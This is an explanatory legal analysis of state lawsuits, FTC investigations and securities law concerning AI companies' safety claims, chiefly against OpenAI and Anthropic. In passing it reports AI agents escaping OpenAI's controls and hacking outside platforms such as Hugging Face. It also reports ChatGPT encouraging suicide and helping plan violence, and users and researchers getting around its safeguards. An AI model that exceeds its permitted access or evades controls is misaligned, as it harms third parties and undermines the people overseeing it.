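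Two counts depend directly on what OpenAI said. The deceptive practices count uses much the same test as the FTC's. In the fraud count, the state also alleges that people relied on OpenAI's assurances, and that the company knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers.

| Statement or practice | Florida's theory | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" (a LinkedIn post) | Fraud and deception: ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers | Self-harm, cognitive decline and addictive use among minors |
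| Safety is "core to our mission" | Fraud and deception: OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information | Encouragement of suicide, and help for people planning killings |
| GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (chief executive Sam Altman); advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm | Deception: ChatGPT can't do complex tasks reliably | Invented court cases, wrong tax and medical advice |
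| Replies in the first person and in emotional language | Deception: they suggest that ChatGPT has human qualities | Dependence, oversharing of personal data, paid upgrades |
| Assurances about safety testing | Deception: OpenAI cut testing short for profit | Harm to people who used the model GPT-4o |

Florida's argument about first-person language is unusual because it treats the chatbot's manner of speaking as a claim. The argument has some logic, since the FTC held that the name "Alpacuna" made a claim by itself. Most adults know that ChatGPT is software, so a judge may find it unreasonable to read "I understand" as a claim to be human. The state has a better argument about children, because the law judges a message by the people it targets.

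The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google release by a day, and spent one week on testing that needed months. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, had been using GPT-4o. If internal documents confirm the allegations about testing, Florida could use them much as the US government used the cigarette companies' memos.

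Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe prompts. The state treats this as proof that the company knew of the risk. Using the report this way may make developers more reluctant to publish their models' flaws. But a developer that publishes a flaw is in legal trouble only if its advertising contradicts what it published, and the cigarette companies did much worse by keeping their findings private.

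The complaint names OpenAI and Altman as defendants. It seeks civil penalties for willful violations, and Florida law counts a violation as willful if the company "should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the ChatGPT logs of the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

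### The request for an injunction

On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, Stan reported. Florida also wants the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT, restrict the chatbot's human-like language, and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and has "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

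The motion relies heavily on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. One agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion also cites tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, although most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

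This evidence supports the request about new models better than it supports the one about advertising. A parent who reads that ChatGPT keeps teens safe is probably thinking about what it will say to their child, not about whether an agent might hack a government website.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry.

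The court could grant the request about misrepresentation and refuse the others. Even that order would need careful drafting, because OpenAI couldn't tell from an instruction not to misrepresent safety which sentences it may publish. The Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce the FTC's order against LabMD because "reasonable" security was too vague. The order against Firestone was easier to follow because it specified the phrase the company could not use and listed what it had to disclose.

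### Nine more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Arkansas, whose complaint names eight OpenAI companies, alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged suicide, fed delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

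Arkansas is suing under two statutes. Its Deceptive Trade Practices Act covers the safety claims. Under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, it alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it for too long. The state wants:

- a penalty of $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person
- refunds for users, and damages
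- an order to stop testing OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work
- a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values

The last two remedies would be extraordinary in a false advertising case. A court normally orders a company to stop or correct a deceptive statement, and OpenAI could do that without changing how it tests models. To win those remedies, Arkansas would have to persuade a judge that the testing itself is an unfair practice that harms people in the state.

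The other complaints describe similar harms. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt others, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, alleging that the company broke consumer protection laws by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The agent hacking incident prompted Alabama to open an investigation under its deceptive practices law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office.

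OpenAI replied to the eight suits by describing its protections. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company says its model for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

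These figures may be accurate, but an average can hide heavy use by a few people. If one teenager in 100 spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. The states' cases are mostly about the few heavy users.

### The cases against Meta

The states had already combined deception and children's privacy claims against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In October 2023, 33 states sued the company together in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. They alleged that Meta had assured the public its platforms were safe for young people while its own research pointed to harm.

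In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had asked for. The maximum was $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. A court might count violations in a similar way in the OpenAI cases.

Then in August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures and quickly urged its competitors to do the same.

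Meta's settlement makes it more attractive for states to sue OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone. Meta settled after years of document disclosure, while the OpenAI cases have only begun. A pattern of harm may also be harder to show with ChatGPT, because each user has a different conversation. But the legal theory doesn't need a new statute. EPIC, a digital privacy group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that "No law has an AI exemption."

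### Is "safe by default" puffery?

OpenAI could argue that its statements are too general for anyone to rely on. This argument would probably work for "core to our mission", since the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed claims based on similar statements about placing a premium on security.

"ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is harder to dismiss. It names a group of users and suggests that the protection is on before anyone changes a setting, and Florida can test both points. OpenAI's best answer is that "helps" promises only some protection. If the teen settings reduce harmful answers, the sentence is literally true. Florida would then have to show that parents took it to mean more, and a survey like Firestone's would be useful evidence.

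The FTC has already treated a boast like Altman's "Ph.D. level experts" as a factual claim. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. OpenAI could point to tests on which its models match people with doctorates. But a person with a doctorate would rarely invent a source, and a good test score doesn't show that the same is true of ChatGPT.

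### Notices that ChatGPT can make mistakes

ChatGPT shows a short notice under the message box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Florida complains that the advertisements contain no such warning. OpenAI can answer that users see the notice where they type, which is a much better place for a warning than a manual that a Tesla driver reads after paying for the car.

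Such notices have helped OpenAI before. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and had quickly found that this one was false.

That reasoning applies best to facts a user can check. The notice covers mistakes, but a teenager who confides in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts isn't looking for information to verify. A parent who reads the notice would learn that the chatbot may get a date wrong, but not that it may encourage self-harm. So the notice qualifies claims about safety much less than claims about accuracy.

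A November 2026 ruling against Anthropic, which concerned usage limits rather than safety, shows how a court may treat a qualification that is hard to find. Anthropic sold its Max subscriptions to the chatbot Claude, at $100 and $200 a month, by promising "5x" or "20x" more usage than its Pro plan, which costs about $20. The increase applied to each five-hour session, but weekly limits rose by much less. The customers who sued calculated that the $200 plan gave only six times Pro's weekly usage on one model.

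In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that its terms clearly referred to usage per session (Mealey's, *Anthropic*, 2026). An asterisk after "more usage" on one of its main sales pages pointed to a qualifying statement. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse was not persuaded, reasoning that people who pay by the month could reasonably expect the usage multiple to apply by the month (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*). The explanation that it applied per session was two hyperlinks away from the main sales pages (Constantin, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, 2026).

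Tse let claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead, along with one plaintiff's claim under a state consumer law. He dismissed claims under two other California statutes and gave the second plaintiff a chance to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. The ruling came early in the case, so Anthropic may still win.

Tse also rejected Anthropic's argument that its subscriptions are neither goods nor services under the state consumer law. That makes it harder for an AI company to argue that consumer law doesn't cover its product at all, though it doesn't settle whether a chatbot counts as goods in a warranty case.

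An asterisk can still work if it leads directly to a short, clear limit. Anthropic could have stated the usage promise's one limit in two words, "per session", but a chatbot's safety has too many limits to state that briefly.

### Section 230 and the cause of the harm

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Social media companies rely on it because their users write the posts. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, so the protection may not apply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court argument, saying that an AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content. OpenAI would have a better argument when ChatGPT only repeats a web page.

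The defense is even weaker against the deception counts, because OpenAI wrote its own advertising. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked a claim that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove fake profiles of a woman, but not a claim that it had broken a promise to remove them. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it let Rose Cipollone's family sue on a cigarette company's warranties. In the federal cases against Meta, the judge found that Section 230 limited some of the states' claims about platform design, but let them pursue claims that Meta had misled the public.

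Causation is a more serious problem for the states, at least in the counts that seek damages for injuries. If a teenager harmed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, Florida would have to show that the chatbot caused the injury, even though he may have been ill before he used it. For the fraud count, Florida would also have to show that he used ChatGPT because he or his parents believed an assurance of safety. The post about keeping teens safe appeared on LinkedIn, a site for professionals, where few teenagers would have seen it.

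In response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around its safeguards. These are reasonable arguments about who caused his death, but they are weaker as a defense of advertising, because a company that knows teenagers can get around its safeguards shouldn't promise parents that the safeguards will work.

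In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused the death. The ruling doesn't bind Florida's state courts, but it will help the attorney general argue that ChatGPT is a product too.

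The states can largely avoid the causation problem when they seek penalties and an injunction. They need to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable people, not that the statements led to a particular death. Although the tragedies are why the advertising matters, the states' simplest case is about the advertising itself.

### Earlier cases about AI performance

The OpenAI suits combine claims about safety with claims about deaths, addiction and privacy. Regulators have also brought narrower cases against companies that overstated how well their AI worked, and those cases show what proof an AI safety claim needs.

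Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools and stadiums, claiming the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that one scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. The agency also alleged that after the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half of its alarms were false. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

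Chatbots involve the same trade-off. A developer can prevent its model from giving dangerous dosage advice by making it refuse every question about medicines, but the model will then also refuse a parent who urgently needs to know how much medicine is safe for a child. A claim that a model avoids dangerous answers therefore means little unless the developer also reports how often it refuses reasonable questions.

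In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. According to the agency, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants of those images. The settlement requires the company to do competent testing before it makes such claims.

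"Free of bias" is an absolute claim, like "safe". A developer could perhaps have defended a statement that error rates differed between named groups by less than a given amount.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a test that didn't match the product's use. The company advertised that its tool identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing and that the tool was right about 53% of the time on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

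Texas brought the case most like a dispute over chatbot safety. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarized patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system generates.) In September 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures or have an independent auditor check them.

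The definition of "severe" matters as much as the number. If it covers only errors that injure a patient, a wrong dose that a nurse happened to catch would not count.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests on a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule for drug trials, dividing three by the number of people, comes from finding the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

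- (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
- *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.0003

So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. Over a billion exchanges, that could mean up to about 300,000 dangerous answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is a billion in less than ten hours.

The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number could be ten or zero. A plaintiff who presented 300,000 as the number of people harmed would make the same kind of error as a developer who presented the clean result as proof of safety.

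Doubling the number of failure-free tests halves the limit. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million exchanges, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Pieces would have needed 300,000 failure-free summaries to support its figure. If a clinician took five minutes to check each one against the patient's records, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A company with an excellent product may still be unable to afford the evidence for such a precise claim.

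The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer that writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 10,000 prompts, but may have learned little more than it would from 100 separate tests. With 100 tests, the limit rises to about 3%.

A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in the conversations that matter most. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five such messages. If ChatGPT handled all five well, its failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 45%. Developers therefore need to test dangerous situations separately and in large numbers.

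### Why real use differs from tests

Even a large, well-designed test shows only how a system performs in the situations tested. Ordinary people describe their problems badly, leave out important details and ignore good advice. Florida's complaint cites a randomized study of this problem, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026). Given full descriptions of medical cases, the AI models identified the relevant conditions about 95% of the time. Members of the public using the same models on those cases identified the conditions less than 35% of the time, no better than people without AI. A developer who advertised the 95% figure would describe the model accurately but mislead people about how well the product works when they use it themselves.

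In the same study, two people described similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in slightly different words. The AI told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Testing only one of those messages would have missed either the failure or the correct answer.

Long conversations raise the risk further. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 3 of every 10,000 exchanges, a conversation of 200 exchanges has about a 6% chance of containing one. The real risk may be higher, because the failure rate can rise as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". Tests on new accounts also miss any effect of ChatGPT's memory feature, which may hold months of stored details about a lonely user. Users who try to get around the safeguards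 push the real rate up further.

Florida's complaint cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes and give detailed plans for drug use. These results are enough to refute a claim that ChatGPT never gives teenagers dangerous advice, but they show little about how often ordinary teenagers receive such advice, because the researchers chose their prompts to test the limits.

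Developers could get better evidence by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of real conversations, with extra samples of long ones and those about self-harm. That would raise privacy problems, and reviewers would sometimes disagree about which answers were dangerous. The results would support a claim about only one model during one period. Still, a court could check that claim against the records, which it can't easily do with a claim that a system is "safe".

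## Claims that an AI company is safe

Some safety claims describe the developer rather than the product. When Anthropic (2026) announced its plan to sell shares to the public, the web page described the company as an "AI safety and research company" whose products "put safety at the frontier." Neither phrase states that its chatbot, Claude, is safe. How cautious a company is does not by itself determine whether its product is safe.

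People still judge the product by the company. A hospital that can't test a model itself may choose the developer with the strongest reputation for caution. Claims about a company also reach people who ignore product advertising, such as legislators, job applicants and investors.

### Facts, opinions and promises

"AI safety and research company" is a statement of fact, and Anthropic could probably support it by showing how many safety researchers it employs. But a carmaker with a crash laboratory could truthfully call itself a safety research company while selling cars that do badly in crashes. A regulator challenging the phrase would have to show that customers take it to mean that Anthropic's products or conduct are safer than its competitors'. "Safety at the frontier" is vaguer, and a judge would probably treat it as puffery, like SolarWinds' statement about placing a premium on security.

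A company's name might express only an aim. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They announced that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people. The company had nothing to sell at the time, so no customer could rely on the name. The FTC's approach to product names like "Alpacuna" would matter once the company had a product to sell.

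A company's legal status can also sound like a safety claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, describes this structure on its cover as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware does not check whether they do. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Like a medical device maker's FDA registration, public benefit status gives customers little evidence that a product is safe.

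An AI company isn't liable just because journalists call it more careful than its competitors. But if it quotes them in an advertisement, the FTC can treat the praise as the company's own claim.

Courts judge a company's promise about the future by what the company intended, because the promise is neither true nor false when made. If its managers never meant to keep the promise, they misrepresented their intentions, which is fraud if the other requirements are met. If they meant it and later changed their minds, they didn't lie, but they may have broken a contract with someone who bargained for the promise.

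### Published safety policies

The FTC has more experience with promises about privacy than with other company promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading kits, promised on its website not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers and rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that breaking the promise was deceptive, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

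The same reasoning applies to an AI safety policy. A developer that publishes "we test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release" and then skips a test has made a false statement about its conduct. If it announces in March that it will stop testing, it hasn't misled a customer who signs up in April. Someone who bought a year's subscription in February has a better complaint, although Gateway's customers were worse off because they could not take their information back. Someone who never used the product but might be harmed by an untested model has no obvious claim under consumer law.

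At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies called these commitments voluntary, but a voluntary promise can still mislead customers. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because each company sets its own thresholds. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, few of whom have heard of the summit. It would have a better case against a company that used the commitments to win customers.

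### Nike's factories and the First Amendment

Companies often describe their own safety while arguing about public policy, and the First Amendment protects political argument much more strongly than advertising. The leading case on statements that combine the two is the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

In the late 1990s Nike faced reports of abuse and low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. It responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying that the factories obeyed local laws on pay, health and safety, and that workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalization.

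How far the First Amendment protected Nike's statements depended on whether they were commercial speech. Courts judge limits on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. Under this test, the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. To restrict other commercial speech, it must show that it has a substantial interest, that its rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. Outside commerce, the First Amendment protects many false statements, because people who feared a lawsuit over every mistake would speak less freely.

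The California court held, 4–3, that Nike's statements were commercial speech. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, addressed customers and people likely to influence them, and made factual statements about its own operations to promote sales. The court also noted that Nike was well placed to check facts about its own factories. Nike's opinions on globalization, or on what companies owe workers abroad, kept full protection.

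Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that Nike's critics could make mistakes freely while Nike could be liable even for an innocent one. That is a serious problem, since a company that fears lawsuits may publish less about its own problems. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a decision. Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a labor-monitoring group, so no court ruled on whether its statements were true.

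The ruling is binding only in California, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. An essay in which a chief executive urges governments to regulate AI would be political speech. A sentence in the same essay about how the company tests its models could be commercial speech, so a court might have to sort the essay sentence by sentence. Judge Tigar, a federal judge in California, took a more protective view of Uber's answers to journalists, although those appeared in independent news articles rather than in Uber's own publications. California has since banned some false statements by large AI developers about catastrophic risk.

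Kasky sued on behalf of the public without claiming a loss of his own. California voters changed the law in 2004 to require that a private plaintiff have lost money or property. Four advocacy groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law will have to meet this requirement. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an account of AI agents that escaped OpenAI's controls in July and hacked an outside platform, which suggests that the groups' main grievance is what the companies did.

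### The FTC's investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had recently disclosed that their agents had hacked outside websites.

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each 50-page subpoena asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic made its share filing public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.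 A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. Deception could be easier to prove. To show that an agent's break-in was unfair, the agency would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers, which was a problem in part of its case against D-Link. For deception, it could compare an advertisement with the company's incident reports and ask what evidence the company had for its claim. But an FTC demand for documents is not an accusation, and many investigations end without a case. Public reporting through early December does not show that the FTC has filed one against either company.

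Anthropic has replied mainly through its filing, where it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. It also wrote that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Anthropic has some grounds for that worry. In February it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that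 the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Still, OpenAI received a document demand of the same length, and a company that is a political target may also have made a misleading claim.

### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic has built more of its identity on safety than its main competitors have. Its original safety policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

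In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

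Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, saw the change as commercial. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms such as chatbot errors.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of prominent figures signed a statement against Anthropic's "safety" branding. In the text, given in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signers object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." The organizers also cited the February change. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers and from people who want AI to advance faster.

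The signers' statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is an opinion based on facts they disclose, so Anthropic would have little chance in a defamation suit. A court might also decide that a company's description of itself as safety-focused is an opinion. Narrower questions can be checked, such as whether Anthropic ran the tests it described and whether it meant its 2023 promise when it made it. Anthropic announced the February change openly, and nobody has produced public evidence that the original promise was insincere. Deception law would be a poor way to punish the company for changing its mind, even though the change disappointed people who had trusted it.

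Anthropic can also point to its refusal to loosen its terms for the military, which lost it government business. A company that cared only about its image could have found a cheaper way to improve it. But the refusal concerned how customers may use Claude, and the critics mostly worry about how quickly Anthropic is building more powerful models.

Much of the disagreement comes from judging Anthropic by different standards. Anthropic defends its work as safer than leaving the most advanced AI to less careful developers, while the signers compare its conduct with its own warnings. Anthropic could be the safest of the leading developers and still be unsafe by the signers' standard, so "safer than our competitors" would be a more accurate slogan than "safe". It would also be easier to challenge in court, because a comparison can be tested against evidence.

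### When an opinion misleads investors

Companies often begin a doubtful statement with "we believe." The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this protects them in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare for taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it for misleading them.

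Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare could be liable for an untrue statement if it did not hold the belief it stated, or if the sentence also contained a false fact. An opinion can also mislead by omission. When a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors expect it to have some basis for that belief, so they may be misled if it never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government disagreed. But, Kagan added, a company need not disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement.

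If a developer writes in its prospectus, "We believe our safeguards are adequate for our current models," leaving out one engineer's worried memo would probably not make the statement misleading. But if the developer had never tested the safeguards against determined attackers, or if a government tester had told it that they failed, investors could argue that it had omitted facts they needed. The words "we believe" would help the company only if it had done the work a reasonable investor would expect before it made such a statement.

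### Safety assurances before and after disasters

Investors and the SEC have brought several cases over physical safety, and they show which assurances cause trouble.

| Company | Assurance | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | It was reforming safety and introducing a new safety management system across its operations | The system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010 | $175 million, but only for people who bought after the explosion |
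| Massey Energy | Its accident rate was better than the industry average | It had left injuries out of the figures; an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in 2010 | $265 million settlement with shareholders |
| Vale | Every one of its dams had a certificate of stability | It had obtained certificates by manipulating safety audits; a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people | $55.9 million settlement with the SEC |
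| Boeing | The 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | Its own review had already found a safety problem | $200 million settlement with the SEC |

Boeing made its statement in November 2018, a month after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the SEC, Boeing knew by then that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety issue and had begun redesigning the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In 2022 the company and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Muilenburg paid $1 million. The SEC relied on provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

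On its own, "as safe as any airplane" is broad enough that a judge might dismiss it as puffery. It became a serious problem for Boeing because the company was reassuring people about a specific danger that its own engineers had found. An AI developer that makes a general claim that its models are safe a few weeks after an incident could be in a similar position, depending on what its internal investigation had found by then.

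Massey's and Vale's assurances were specific enough to check. An accident rate like Massey's depends on which accidents the company counts, much as Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate depended on what counted as "severe." Vale's "every dam" claim depended on the quality of the audits. If a developer advertises that all its models have passed an outside evaluation, it should expect questions about who chose the evaluator and what the evaluator could see.

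It was easier to sue Massey than to convict its chief executive, Don Blankenship, of lying. After the explosion, the company told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations. In 2015 a jury found Blankenship guilty of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of securities fraud and of making false statements. Prosecutors had to prove a deliberate falsehood beyond a reasonable doubt, which is difficult when the statement is about what a company does not condone.

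BP's shareholders had trouble showing what a false safety claim had cost them. Those who bought before the explosion argued that BP had understated the risk of a disaster and should cover the losses they suffered when one happened. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that they could not sue as a class, because some would have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and the court would have had to ask each buyer. People who bought after the explosion could sue as a class, because they claimed that false estimates of the size of the spill had kept the price too high.

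The same problem would arise if an AI developer understated the chance of a catastrophe and the catastrophe then occurred. Many investors in AI companies already accept a small chance of an enormous loss, so a court might conclude that a slightly larger chance would not have deterred them.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, completed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The law is stricter about a registration statement than about almost anything else a company publishes. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if the document contained a material misstatement when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors do not have to prove intent or even carelessness.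 Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

The law limits how much an investor can recover. If someone bought a share in the offering for $100 and sues when it trades at $60, the starting figure for damages is $40. If the company proves that $30 of the fall came from a general slump in technology stocks, the investor recovers $10. Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, which is usually easy soon after an offering and difficult once insiders start selling other shares.

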